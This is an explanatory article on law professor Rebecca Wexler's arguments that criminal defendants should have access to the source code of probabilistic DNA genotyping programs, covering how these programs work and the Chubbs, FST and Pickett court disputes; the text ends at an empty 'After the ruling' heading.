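# Rebecca Wexler on defense access to probabilistic genotyping source code

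## What DNA mixture software does and why defendants ask for its code

Rebecca Wexler is an American law professor who studies evidence, technology and secrecy in criminal cases. Much of her work concerns probabilistic genotyping, which uses a statistical model, run as software, to interpret DNA samples that are mixed, tiny or degraded. The makers of these programs have often refused to show defendants the code, claiming it is a trade secret. Wexler argues that trade secrecy should never let a vendor withhold relevant evidence from a criminal defendant, and that outside researchers should be free to test the programs.

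Wexler came to the subject through defense work. In 2016–17, after Yale Law School, she held a fellowship in the criminal defense practice of the Legal Aid Society, New York City's largest public defender, and was lawyer-in-residence at Data & Society, a research institute on the social effects of technology. Her Legal Aid cases involved several kinds of computer-derived evidence, including probabilistic DNA software, according to Data & Society's profile, *Rebecca Wexler*. She then clerked for two federal judges, taught at Berkeley from 2019 to 2025, and spent part of 2023 as an adviser in the White House science office. She has since moved to Columbia Law School, where she is a professor of law, according to the school's 2025 profile, *Rebecca Wexler*.

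### Why mixed samples are hard to read

A forensic laboratory copies a person's DNA at a set of chosen sites, or loci, rather than reading the whole genome. At each locus, the number of repeats of a short sequence varies between people. Each variant is called an allele, and a person has two at every locus, one from each parent. A machine sorts the copies by length and draws a chart on which each allele appears as a peak. A good sample from one person shows one or two peaks per locus, and an analyst can compare them directly with a suspect's profile.

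Now suppose two people handled a gun, and the chart shows alleles 12, 13, 14 and 15 at one locus. Those four alleles can be grouped into two pairs in three ways, and only one grouping is right. Peak heights help if one person left much more DNA than the other, since that person's two peaks will be taller, but they help very little if both people left similar amounts.

Real samples are usually harder to interpret than this, as Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. People share common alleles, so peaks from different contributors overlap, and three people may leave no more peaks than two people would. The copying process also produces "stutter", small false peaks that usually sit one repeat away from a real allele. A stutter peak can be mistaken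 for an allele from someone who left little DNA, or can hide one. In very small samples, chance strongly affects what the laboratory detects. A contributor's allele may fail to appear (drop-out), or a stray fragment may add an allele that was never part of the sample (drop-in). Nobody knows for certain how many people contributed to a crime scene sample, so the analyst has to estimate the number, and most programs need that estimate before they can start.

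Older methods treated each allele as either present or absent, which left analysts with no sound way to handle drop-out. Probabilistic genotyping software instead assigns weights to sets of allele pairs that the contributors might have had. It calculates what chart each set would tend to produce and gives more weight to the sets that fit the real chart better. There are far too many sets to try one by one, so some programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random sampling technique that takes most of its steps among sets that fit well.

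The software lets laboratories produce statistics for many more DNA mixtures. Legal scholar David Kaye (2022) reviews the evidence behind one program in *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software*. He describes a study of old New York cases in which the software produced a statistic for 81 mixture items, whereas human analysts had done so for 25 of them. Butler and colleagues are critical of much of the public evidence, but they still call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for interpreting mixtures.

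### The programs

More than a dozen such programs exist, according to *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, but three recur in American disputes over source code.

TrueAllele belongs to Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh whose founder, Mark Perlin, invented it. Police and prosecutors had used it in more than 850 criminal cases by March 2021, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny*. Defense teams have used it too, sometimes to help clear their clients.

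STRmix comes from two public forensic science bodies, one in New Zealand and one in South Australia. Its creator says it has been used in over 220,000 cases worldwide. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022), which Wexler co-wrote, repeats that figure.

The Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, was the in-house program of New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner. Abebe and colleagues give a figure of over 1,300 cases between 2011 and 2017. The office later replaced it with STRmix, after a federal judge had ordered access to the code. (These counts are not strictly comparable, since a laboratory may run a program in a case that never reaches trial.)

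### The likelihood ratio

The program gives the analyst a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by the probability of the data if an unrelated person did. A ratio above 1 favors the suspect as the contributor, and a ratio below 1 favors an unrelated person.

Take an invented sample with three loci. At the first locus, both of the suspect's alleles appear, and the data are 10 times as probable if he contributed as if a stranger did. At the second they appear again and are rarer in the population, so the ratio is 20. At the third, one of his alleles is missing from the chart. He could still be a contributor, but only if that allele dropped out, and the ratio there is 0.1. If the loci are independent, the ratios multiply:

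10 × 20 × 0.1 = 20

Without the third locus, the combined ratio would have been 200. How much that locus lowers the ratio also depends on the model. A program that treated drop-out as more common might give 0.5 at the third locus, which would make the combined ratio 100 from the same chart.

A ratio of 20 multiplies whatever odds a juror held, before hearing the DNA evidence, that the suspect contributed. If the other evidence put those odds at 1 to 1,000, the DNA moves them to 20 to 1,000, or 1 to 50, not to 20 to 1. On the verbal scale that US laboratories commonly use, 20 counts as "limited support", while "very strong support" begins at a million. Ratios in casework can be far higher. The Markup reports that Cybergenetics experts testified to a ratio of 21.4 trillion in a federal gun case in Pittsburgh.

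Analysts can test a blood alcohol instrument by running a sample of known concentration and seeing how far off the reading is. They can't check the 21.4 trillion figure this way, because nobody can prepare a DNA sample with a known likelihood ratio. The ratio depends on the model, the population data and the two hypotheses as well as on the sample. Butler and colleagues write that any given sample has "no single, true likelihood ratio", and they cite Christopher Steele and David Balding, of University College London, among the scientists who share this view.

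In a textbook example, a mixture was examined at only two loci. The likelihood ratio was 4,143 if the analyst assumed that the victim's DNA was in the sample. It was 1,144 without that assumption and with a standard correction for shared ancestry, and 8 if the alternative source was the suspect's untested brother. None of the three is a mistake, because the calculations compare different hypotheses or rest on different assumptions.

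Programs can also disagree with each other. In the test data behind *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, STRmix's ratio for one two-person mixture was over 1,000 times that of EuroForMix, an open-source program, while for another mixture EuroForMix's ratio was over 1,000 times higher. Gaps that large seem unusual. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a survey of the field, puts the typical difference between the two programs' ratios for mixtures at less than a factor of ten.

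Because the ratios have no true value to be compared against, most testing is indirect. One approach is to check a large group of ratios for consistency. Among people who did not contribute to the mixture, a ratio of a million or more should turn up at most about once in a million comparisons. But checking a ratio of a billion this way takes over a billion comparisons, or a statistical shortcut.

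Steele, Greenhalgh and Balding (2014), in *Verifying likelihoods for low template DNA profiles using multiple replicates*, proposed another check. The ratio against a suspect should be highest when the contributor's profile is known perfectly, and it then equals one divided by the chance that a random person has that profile. As a laboratory repeats its test on a poor sample, the software's ratio should rise toward this limit without exceeding it. Their own program, likeLTD, passed the check. A program that fails clearly has a fault, but one that passes could still produce ratios that are below the limit and quite inaccurate.

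### Three questions about a program

A defendant who faces one of these numbers can ask whether the statistical model is sound, whether the code implements the model correctly, and how often the program errs on samples like the one in the case. Each question requires different evidence, but people on both sides of the dispute tend to conflate them.

A statistician can judge much of the model from published papers, but papers leave things out. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer and defense expert in the case that led to *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2021), told the court that systems like TrueAllele have dozens or hundreds of parameters, each affecting the program's behavior. The source code, the human-readable instructions from which developers build the program, shows which choices they made. Validation studies, which test a program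 on samples whose true contributors are usually known, also help assess the model, since a bad model should sooner or later give bad results.

The source code matters most for the second question. An expert who has it, together with the design documents and bug reports, can compare the program with the published equations. With only the executable, the version that runs on data, the expert can notice a strange result but may be unable to find its cause. Validation studies that lack unusual inputs may also miss errors that appear only with those inputs. The makers of STRmix have acknowledged bugs that affected 60 cases in Australia, according to The Markup.

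Answering the third question requires tests, because reading code does not by itself yield an error rate. In a 2015 study that Kaye summarizes, Cybergenetics and a California crime laboratory mixed the DNA of five known people in different combinations. TrueAllele excluded true contributors more often when the mixture had more people or less DNA. With a nanogram of DNA from two people, it made this error in none of 20 comparisons. With a nanogram from five people, it did so in 9 of 50, and with a fifth of a nanogram from five people, in 19 of 50.

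False inclusions were much rarer. At the higher amount, none of the 600,000 comparisons of simulated strangers with two-person mixtures produced a ratio above 1. With five-person mixtures, 1,301 of 1.5 million comparisons did, and the highest ratio was 1,592. So most errors favored the suspect. Kaye concludes that TrueAllele separates contributors from non-contributors quite well within certain ranges, but that the studies cannot confirm the size of a ratio in the billions.

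Those results are good evidence about mixtures similar to the ones tested, but little evidence about a sample with less DNA or a different balance between contributors. Abebe and colleagues imagine a program that is right for 99% of mixtures and always wrong for the rest. Its average accuracy would be excellent, but it would be useless to a defendant whose sample falls in the 1%. An expert with the executable could investigate this by running known samples that resemble the one in the case. The Markup reports that Cybergenetics has made TrueAllele available to either side for testing. Published studies are currently a weaker substitute because, as Butler and colleagues found, public validation data lack the detail outsiders need to assess reliability.

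Abebe and colleagues also point out that, of eight TrueAllele validation studies in an earlier draft of the NIST review, seven had Perlin as a co-author and the eighth thanked him and two of his employees for their help. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists that advised the White House, had addressed this problem in its 2016 report on forensic science. PCAST had no objection to developers testing their own methods, but it held that establishing validity also requires, in the words Kaye quotes, "scientific evaluation by other scientific groups that did not develop the method". It wanted those groups to examine both the method and whether the software implements it correctly.

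PCAST asked for independent research review, in which people with no stake in the result study the software outside any one case. In adversarial review, experts working for the defense examine the prosecution's software in a particular case. Wexler wants both, and neither can fully replace the other. An outside researcher may never test a sample like the defendant's, while a defense expert has a client, a deadline and usually a small budget.

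### The law on secrecy and expert evidence

A defense expert's access to the code depends partly on trade secret privilege, a rule of evidence that lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it in court. Most rules of evidence aim, at least on their face, at accurate verdicts, but Wexler says in the Columbia profile that privileges "keep things secret and make decisions less accurate". They do this to protect something else, in this case a company's lead over its competitors.

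A judge can also order the vendor to hand over the material under a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. An expert might have to sign a confidentiality agreement and use the code only for that case. The New Jersey court did this in *Pickett* when it ordered access to TrueAllele's source code. Vendors' objections therefore depend partly on whether they can trust such orders to protect their code.

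Disputes over source code often begin at an admissibility hearing, where a judge decides whether the jury may hear expert evidence. American courts use two main tests. Under *Frye*, a 1923 decision, the judge asks whether the method is generally accepted in its field. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the judge considers general acceptance along with whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, and the standards that govern its use. Secrecy can cause difficulty under either test. In a *Frye* court, the parties may argue over whether computer scientists can accept a program whose code they have not seen, and in a *Daubert* court, over whether the known error rate applies to a sample like the one in the case.

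If the judge admits the evidence, the defense can still attack it before the jury. Abebe and colleagues stress that lawyers may need the information well before either stage, because a defendant considering a plea offer has to decide how much weight to give the DNA result without any hearing on it.

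## Wexler's case against a trade secret privilege, 2015 to 2018

In January 2015 the California Court of Appeal allowed the maker of TrueAllele to withhold its source code from Martell Chubbs, a murder defendant. Lawyers usually refer to the decision, *The People v. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County* (2015), as *Chubbs*. Wexler was writing about it by that October, and she later responded to much of the court's reasoning in her own argument.

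### The *Chubbs* decision

Prosecutors charged Chubbs with killing a 17-year-old in Long Beach in 1977. A private laboratory had found that his DNA matched the main male profile in a sample from the victim's body, and estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would share that profile. Prosecutors then sent the sample to Cybergenetics. Using TrueAllele, Perlin reported a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion, comparing Chubbs with an unrelated Black person as the source. Chubbs's lawyer wanted the source code so she could question Perlin about the gap between the two figures. She said the DNA was the only evidence connecting her client to the victim.

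Cybergenetics refused, but offered to run TrueAllele on a limited set of defense data and to show defense experts how the program worked. It would not give them an executable, which it priced at $60,000.

The trial judge thought Chubbs did not need the code to contest admissibility under California's version of the *Frye* test. But he ruled that Chubbs could not properly confront Perlin without it, and that a protective order would safeguard the company's interests. Perlin brought an encrypted copy to court in August 2014. The judge said he would limit disclosure, but that some of the code would be revealed at trial. Prosecutors then refused to hand over the code, and the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

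The appeal court reversed him, mainly because it thought the defense had not shown a need for the code. It borrowed a test from a civil case about a tire maker's secret formulas. That test required anyone seeking a trade secret to first make a "particularized showing" that it was relevant and necessary. Chubbs argued that in criminal cases California law gave trade secret owners only two protections, a protective order and a closed courtroom. The judges replied that it made no sense to force disclosure, even with those protections, before a defendant had shown any need.

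Chubbs's expert, Allan Jamieson, had said that access to the code was the only satisfactory way to assess the TrueAllele result, but the court faulted him for not explaining how he would use the code. Perlin had declared that the program had about 170,000 lines of code and that reading them would yield nothing meaningful. The defense already had his articles, patent documents and manuals. The judges also agreed with the 2012 Pennsylvania decision in *Commonwealth v. Foley* that scientists can validate a program without public access to its code. They followed the California Supreme Court, which had declined to extend the constitutional right to confront witnesses to privileged material before trial.

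The defense had presented a thin case, and a better-prepared defendant might have passed the same test. A second expert filed a declaration on why the code was necessary, but only on appeal, and the judges declined to consider it. The court left its opinion unpublished, so California courts generally can't rely on it. Pamela Samuelson (2017) writes in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, a review of Wexler's work for the online journal Jotwell, that the opinion still influenced judges in some other states. She describes *Chubbs* as the first appellate decision to use the privilege to block a defense request of this kind.

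Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and received a sentence of seven years and eight months, according to a 2022 presentation by Cybergenetics. The company also lists the likelihood ratios that other software gave on the same data. The lowest, about 10,000, came from a method labeled mCPI. The rest range from about 5 billion (CPI and LRmix) to just over a quintillion (a later version of likeLTD), with STRmix at about 25 quadrillion. All of them favor Chubbs as a contributor, so a coding error in TrueAllele is unlikely to have created the match. The size of TrueAllele's ratio is less certain, since it is about 300 million times LRmix's.

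Pennsylvania trial judges, who already had *Foley* as precedent, refused requests for TrueAllele's code in two double-homicide cases near Pittsburgh, BuzzFeed News reported in *People Are Going To Prison Thanks To DNA Software*. Wexler later opened her main article with a Pennsylvania defendant who faced the death penalty and could not get the code of the program that had produced the critical evidence against him.

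### From secret code to private ownership

Early on, Wexler criticized secret code in general. In *Convicted by Code* (2015), an article for Slate, she discussed *Chubbs* and grouped forensic software with the code in elevators, airplanes and medical devices. She wrote that third parties cannot inspect source code that companies refuse to publish.

Two years later, in a New York Times op-ed, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), she identified private ownership as "the root of the problem". Developers sell these tools for profit and treat them as trade secrets, and they often refuse to disclose details to defendants even under a protective order. A company could resolve the complaint about refusing disclosure under a protective order without publishing anything, by letting a defense expert see the code on confidential terms.

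### The argument of the 2018 article

In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), Wexler argues that no trade secret privilege should exist in criminal proceedings. An owner could still ask for a protective order, like those courts use for a witness's medical records, but could not block the defendant's access altogether. She wants judges to stop carrying the privilege over from civil cases and legislatures to limit owners to protective orders. Because she relies on evidence law, her proposal doesn't depend on how courts read the right to confront witnesses.

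Wexler's argument begins with archival research. According to Samuelson's summary, courts at first recognized no privilege for trade secrets because they put the truth ahead of a witness's commercial interests. In the early twentieth century John Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, favored a privilege in civil suits, while the federal judge Learned Hand opposed it. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model laws, eventually sided with Wigmore. No state had such a privilege for criminal cases until California changed its statute in 1991, and that change was meant to keep secrets from the public, not from defendants.

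This history is most useful where no statute decides whether the privilege applies, since it shows that judges can refuse the privilege without overturning a long tradition. It is less useful in California because the 1991 statute sets out what an owner must do to assert the privilege "during a criminal proceeding", which suggests that lawmakers thought the privilege applied in criminal cases. Chubbs argued for a reading close to Wexler's and lost. By her count, at least 21 states have written some trade secret privilege into their evidence rules, so part of what she proposes needs legislation.

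Wexler next argues that a privilege encourages owners to claim too much as secret. The owner decides what to call secret, and a defendant who has not seen the material will struggle to dispute the label. Wexler describes a company selling gunshot-detection systems that refused to comply with a defense subpoena. She also describes a California lawyer who could not get trade secret evidence under a protective order, even after telling the court they had never violated a court order in 30 years.

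The privilege also makes defendants prove their need for evidence before they have seen it. Among other things, the court in *Chubbs* wanted to know how an expert would use the code and what it might reveal to help the defense. An expert can answer the first question without access, for example, by explaining how to check code against published equations. The second is much harder because nobody can describe an unknown error. Wexler's argument is stronger on this point, although Jamieson's failure to answer even the first question made the court's decision easier.

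The test is also harsher in criminal cases than in the civil suits it came from. Civil litigants can demand a wide range of documents and testimony from each other, and may learn enough that way to show why they need a secret formula. Criminal defendants have much narrower powers to demand evidence. Wexler therefore argues that applying the same evidence rule to both kinds of case will produce unequal results.

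Wexler also uses the narrowness of discovery to answer the fear of abuse. The ordinary rules on subpoenas already prevent a defendant from demanding a company's code out of curiosity. In *Chubbs*, the judges themselves quoted the California rule that a defendant must give specific facts to justify a subpoena for a third party's records. They could have rejected a baseless request under that rule, without any privilege. The privilege added the requirement that the code be necessary to the defense as well as relevant.

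Once a request passes the screen, a protective order can limit the harm from disclosure. California's statute lets a judge restrict the material to the lawyers, require the defendant to view it with counsel present, and vet each expert. A judge can also close part of the trial. These powers address most of Cybergenetics' concerns, including that some code would be revealed in open court.

Finally, Wexler argues that the privilege gives owners more protection than trade secret law itself does. That law punishes misappropriation, such as a rival's theft of a formula, but allows anyone to work out the secret independently. A defendant who wants to cross-examine a witness is very unlikely to start a DNA software company. Defense experts are a more realistic worry, since one consultant who advised Chubbs's lawyer to seek the code had helped develop a program similar to TrueAllele. But the California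 statute already requires judges to reject experts with competing economic interests unless no others are available.

### What a defense expert found in New York's program

Problems can go unnoticed while code stays secret, and FST, the program of New York City's medical examiner, is an example. The medical examiner's office claimed that its code was a trade secret, as did the makers of TrueAllele and STRmix. Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022) recount FST's history in court in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*. One New York judge admitted FST evidence and another rejected it. Later judges mostly followed the first, and one saw no need to repeat the inquiry.

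That position failed in *United States v. Kevin Johnson*, a federal gun possession case. Siems and colleagues report that the office asked Judge Valerie Caproni to block the request for the code, arguing that its "property rights should be respected". In July 2016 she found the code relevant to a *Daubert* hearing and provided for its disclosure under a protective order, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*.

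Nathaniel Adams, later the defense expert in *Pickett*, carried out the review. He was the first defense expert to examine FST's code, and he found a hidden function, as *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* describes. Buckleton and Curran (2020) write in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* that the function makes the program ignore a locus. Critics objected that the software gave no signal when this happened and that no publication had disclosed it, as Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020) note in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*.

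Ignoring a locus has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. In the invented three-locus sample described earlier, with ratios of 10, 20 and 0.1, dropping the third locus raises the combined ratio from 20 to 200, so the evidence against the suspect looks ten times as strong. If the program drops the second locus instead, the combined ratio is 10 × 0.1 = 1, and the DNA evidence favors neither side. Dropping a locus can therefore help either side, and the size of the effect depends on the locus.

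Gasston and colleagues built a near copy of FST and tried the function on three-person mixtures with five or six alleles at a locus. With so many alleles present, a large share of the population may match by chance, so a match there is weak evidence against a person. The locus can still help a defendant whose alleles do not all appear, and that defendant would want to know that the program had discarded it.

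Siems and colleagues, drawing on a ProPublica investigation, report that the office rewrote parts of FST after validating it and putting it into use, to fix problems that had come up in real cases. The office did not tell the state oversight commission about the change or run another full validation study. Judges who relied on the original studies were therefore relying on tests of a different version. Adams, Lorenz and colleagues (2019) stress in *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* that such seemingly minor modifications can be significant.

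In October 2017 the office's general counsel, Florence Hutner, told Caproni that the office "continues to stand behind the science" in the code, according to a ProPublica story that Route Fifty republished as *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017). She said that published criticism of FST reflected a substantial misunderstanding of the code, made worse by redactions in the expert affidavits, and the office agreed to release those affidavits in full. The function's existence doesn't prove that any particular result was badly wrong. To show that, someone would have to run the case's data with and without the function.

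FST strongly supports Wexler's point about burdens of proof, since no defendant could have described the hidden function in a request for the code. It fits her emphasis on private ownership less well, because a public laboratory built it and still fought disclosure.

It also gives some reason to doubt Wexler's confidence in protective orders. Caproni lifted her protective order in October 2017, after ProPublica argued that the public had an interest in the code. ProPublica then published it. The medical examiner's office did not oppose lifting the order, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a company objected. But a vendor could reasonably ask how long a protective order will last.

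### Would disclosure deter innovation?

Vendors' main policy argument is that without secrecy nobody would pay to develop this software. Perlin told the court in *Chubbs* that Cybergenetics had invested millions of dollars over 20 years, and that rivals with the source code could easily copy the program. In *Foley* the Pennsylvania court reasoned that it would be impossible to market TrueAllele "if it were available for free". Wexler's own account of the law gives this argument some support. She notes that a 2014 Supreme Court decision made software harder to patent, and therefore expects developers to rely more on trade secrets.

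The *Foley* court's remark does not apply to her proposal, however, because an expert who reads code under a protective order gets no right to use or sell it, and laboratories would still have to buy licenses. According to Samuelson's summary, Wexler adds that openness might encourage innovation by stopping companies from overprotecting their programs, and that prizes and government grants could pay for development.

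Siems and colleagues also question whether a copied program would find buyers. Laboratories buy this software to produce evidence that judges will admit, and judges rely heavily on earlier rulings about the same program. A new seller with copied code would lack those rulings. Laboratories within a state tend to choose the same program, and most states that started with TrueAllele had kept it. Several open-source programs were free to copy, yet only Colorado had made considerable use of one, and it later adopted STRmix too. If few laboratories wanted the free programs, a copy of TrueAllele would probably also have trouble finding buyers.

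This is a good argument about copying, but the evidence for it is a pattern of purchases and court citations, which could have other causes. For instance, laboratories may have avoided open-source programs because they wanted training and technical support. TrueAllele's head start also did not prevent STRmix from winning most of the states that adopted such software later, so an established vendor does face competition, even if its rivals have so far written their own code.

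Siems and colleagues also argue that secrecy can misdirect innovation. Police and crime laboratories choose the software, and they gain more directly from solving cases than from avoiding mistaken arrests. Defense scrutiny is supposed to correct for this by making unreliable evidence harder to use. If developers expected experts to read their code, they would have a stronger reason to find and fix errors.

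STRmix offers some evidence that limited disclosure and commercial success can coexist. Its developers have fought court orders to produce the code, but they let defense experts see it under a confidentiality agreement and tight restrictions, and most states now use the program.

Cybergenetics also moved toward disclosure. In *Chubbs*, Perlin had said that the company never disclosed its source code to outsiders. In the conclusion of her article, reprinted by Boing Boing (2018), Wexler reports that the company began offering defense experts limited access under protective orders after she posted a draft in February 2017. She uses the offer to illustrate that such orders are enough. The timing doesn't show that her draft caused the offer, since defense lawyers had been demanding the code for years and Caproni had ruled on FST seven months before the draft appeared. But the offer does weaken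 Perlin's claim that disclosure would cause irreparable harm, at least when Cybergenetics sets the terms.

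## State v. Pickett and what followed in court, 2021 onward

In February 2021 the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, ruled that Corey Pickett's lawyers could have TrueAllele's source code under a protective order. The result was the opposite of that in *Chubbs*, which had involved the same program six years earlier.

The case began in Jersey City in April 2017, when two police officers saw two men fire handguns into a group of people. The shots killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara, and police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Traditional DNA analysis showed that Pickett was the main contributor to two samples from the mask. The swabs from the guns did not meet the criteria for that analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele software identified Pickett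 as a source of DNA on the revolver and the mask. It did not link Ferrara to any sample.

Pickett therefore faced much more evidence, apart from the software's results, than Chubbs had. But New Jersey courts had never ruled on TrueAllele, and prosecutors had to show at a *Frye* hearing that it was generally accepted. Perlin testified for the program for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the source code and development records.

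### The terms of inspection

By this time Cybergenetics was willing to show its code, and the two sides fought mainly over the terms. The code was 170,000 lines of MATLAB, a mathematical programming language, and Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to finish it. Under the company's first offer, an expert could view the code only under supervision and on video, could take only handwritten notes, and had to give them to Cybergenetics afterwards.

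Prosecutors later dropped the demand for the notes and several other conditions. These differences remained:

| | Prosecution's terms | Defense's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The prosecutor's office, under supervision | A stand-alone computer supplied by Cybergenetics |
| Records | Handwritten notes only, no photographs or copies | Notes, extracts and screenshots for the expert's report |
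| Tools | Viewing only | Any software necessary for the review |
| Breach | Automatic $1,000,000 liability, even for negligence, plus $3,000,000 of insurance | Civil and criminal sanctions for willful violations |

The Markup reports that the defense learned at one point that its expert, Adams, would have to read the code on a read-only iPad. Adams objected that he could not compile or run the code under Cybergenetics' terms. He also could not email the biologists and statisticians whose help he would need.

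The judges agreed that such terms would prevent a useful review. Perlin's estimate weakened the prosecution's position, since no expert could spend eight years reading code by eye before a hearing. The judges also knew of no court that had imposed this kind of automatic financial liability. A model order that the federal court in Northern California uses for patent suits, where the financial stakes can be very high, has no such penalty. The defense's order addressed the main commercial worry by excluding any expert who developed competing software or had a commercial or employment interest in it.

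### The ruling and the reasons for it

Presiding Judge Douglas Fasciale wrote the opinion. Under the new rule, when prosecutors rely on novel probabilistic genotyping software, the defendant can obtain its source code and the records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. The defendant must first show a "particularized need", and the trial judge considers four factors:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering a party to try to produce the material, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
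2. how specific the request is;
3. what means exist to protect the company's intellectual property, such as a protective order;
4. any other relevant facts particular to the case.

The wording resembles the "particularized showing" that *Chubbs* required, but a defendant can meet this test more easily. In New Jersey the availability of a protective order counts in favor of disclosure from the start, while in *Chubbs* it became relevant only after the defendant had shown a need for the code. Pickett's lawyers had also prepared better, with a 24-page declaration from Adams on what he needed and why. Defendants still carry a real burden. In 2020 the same court set aside an order to disclose the algorithms behind a ballistics imaging device because the defendant had offered nothing concrete to show he needed them.

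Prosecutors argued that existing research proved TrueAllele reliable. They could point to 36 validation studies, but only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. None of the 36 examined whether the code correctly carried out the method. Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and justice, argued in a brief supporting Pickett that the version used in his case was newer than every study the prosecution cited. These are good reasons to want an outside check, but the studies still have value because they measured how often the program errs, which a code review cannot do.

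The judges were also unpersuaded by the 18 courts that had refused outside review of TrueAllele's code. Fasciale traced much of this case law to *Foley*, a 2012 case in which Pennsylvania judges relied on two published studies without mentioning that Perlin had helped write both. Later courts, including the one in *Chubbs*, cited *Foley* without looking further, and Fasciale called the result a "house of cards".

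The Attorney General of New Jersey replied in *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae* that those other courts had heard live testimony. The objection is fair, because the judges in *Pickett* relied on written declarations to decide whether the code was needed. The Attorney General also claimed that 21 other states had rejected disclosure, which is harder to support. The vendor's own list of rulings, Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code*, covers only 11 other states, and in one of them, Virginia, a judge had ordered production of the code in 2019.

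Fasciale gave more weight to *State v. Chun* (2008), in which New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of the Alcotest 7110 breathalyzer to disclose its code. Outside reviewers found significant errors in it. He considered the reasoning in *Chun* binding, and thought DNA software needed a code review even more than a breathalyzer did, because a likelihood ratio has no true value to check it against. He concluded that the closest substitute was to examine how the developers had written the code. That conclusion seems too strong, because a reviewer can establish that a program follows its model and still know little about whether the model is good.

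### What the STRmix errors show

The opinion is least convincing on STRmix. Fasciale wrote that independent analysts had reviewed its source code and discovered false results in 60 cases. Two pages later he accepted that testing, not code review, had first revealed the errors.

The program's developers published a rebuttal within two weeks. According to STRmix (2021), 14 coding errors had been found since the program's release. Users or developers noticed three because of odd results and found the other 11 by calculating intermediate steps separately and comparing the answers. Outside experts had inspected the code three times without finding an error that affected performance, even though some of the 14 were present at the time.

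The developers also disputed the account of the 60 Queensland cases. Laboratory analysts there had found the error, and it did not change the result in every case. The laboratory issued 24 amended statements, all before the cases reached court. Some contained the same ratio as before, because Australian laboratories round every ratio above 100 billion down to that figure. The ratio also stayed the same in the murder case that had attracted press attention.

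The developers have an interest in this version of events, but the newspaper article that Fasciale cited matches their account of the murder case. Their account is a reason to doubt that code review will catch every important error. It also confirms that a program can be used in casework with errors that its validation missed, which was the defense's main worry.

A second dispute concerned Adams, who had reviewed STRmix's code and later testified about it in *State v. Fair*, a Washington State case over access to TrueAllele's code. Fasciale quoted the judge's finding there that Adams had identified problems that "negatively affected the functioning of the software". The developers checked the transcript and found no such statement. Adams had testified only that he learned things from the code that were important for understanding the program and unavailable elsewhere. That testimony supports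 giving experts access, but it isn't evidence of a fault.

Prosecutors overreached in the other direction by asserting that testing had uncovered the problems in FST too, although Adams had found its hidden function in the code. They relied on a paper by STRmix's developers, who had written that the function "was rediscovered by testing", according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*. Testing could have found the function, but the code review found it first. The FST case therefore supports the court's decision much better than the STRmix case does.

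### Wexler's reading of *Pickett*

Wexler discussed the decision in *It's time to end the trade secret evidentiary privilege among forensic algorithm vendors*, published by Brookings in July 2021. She called the New Jersey court "the first court in the nation to reject such a privilege". The privilege is a vendor's claimed right to withhold relevant evidence entirely from defense experts. She also disclosed that she had consulted on the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill that would abolish the privilege in criminal cases.

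Her description fits the outcome better than the legal reasoning. A New Jersey statute gives the owner of a trade secret a privilege to refuse disclosure, unless this would conceal fraud or "otherwise work injustice". The judges quoted the statute and left it in force, whereas Wexler's 2018 proposal would remove the privilege. They held that a defendant can obtain whatever a fair trial requires even when an owner establishes the privilege, but that the defendant must show the need.

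The prosecution had not really defended total secrecy either. The trial prosecutor had agreed that the State needed only suitable protection for Cybergenetics before giving access. At the appeal hearing, the Attorney General's lawyer conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the State. *Pickett* is therefore a weaker precedent against a vendor that refuses all access than Wexler's sentence suggests.

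*Pickett* appears to be the first published appellate decision to order access to a commercial DNA program's code over a trade secret objection, though courts had ordered access to source code before. Fasciale cited the order for FST's code, the breathalyzer case and an Illinois order covering STRmix's code. STRmix's developers say that they negotiated the Illinois order and did not need to be compelled. In the Virginia case, nobody had filed a motion to block the request.

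Some of Fasciale's language is very close to Wexler's. He wrote that intellectual property law exists to stop theft by competitors and "was never meant to justify concealing relevant information" from the parties to a prosecution. He cited several legal scholars but not her. Upturn's brief, however, cited her 2018 article to support the statement that courts should not put trade secrets ahead of justice, and Fasciale repeated that statement almost word for word when he summarized the brief. The brief is the only visible way her work might have influenced the decision.

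### After the ruling

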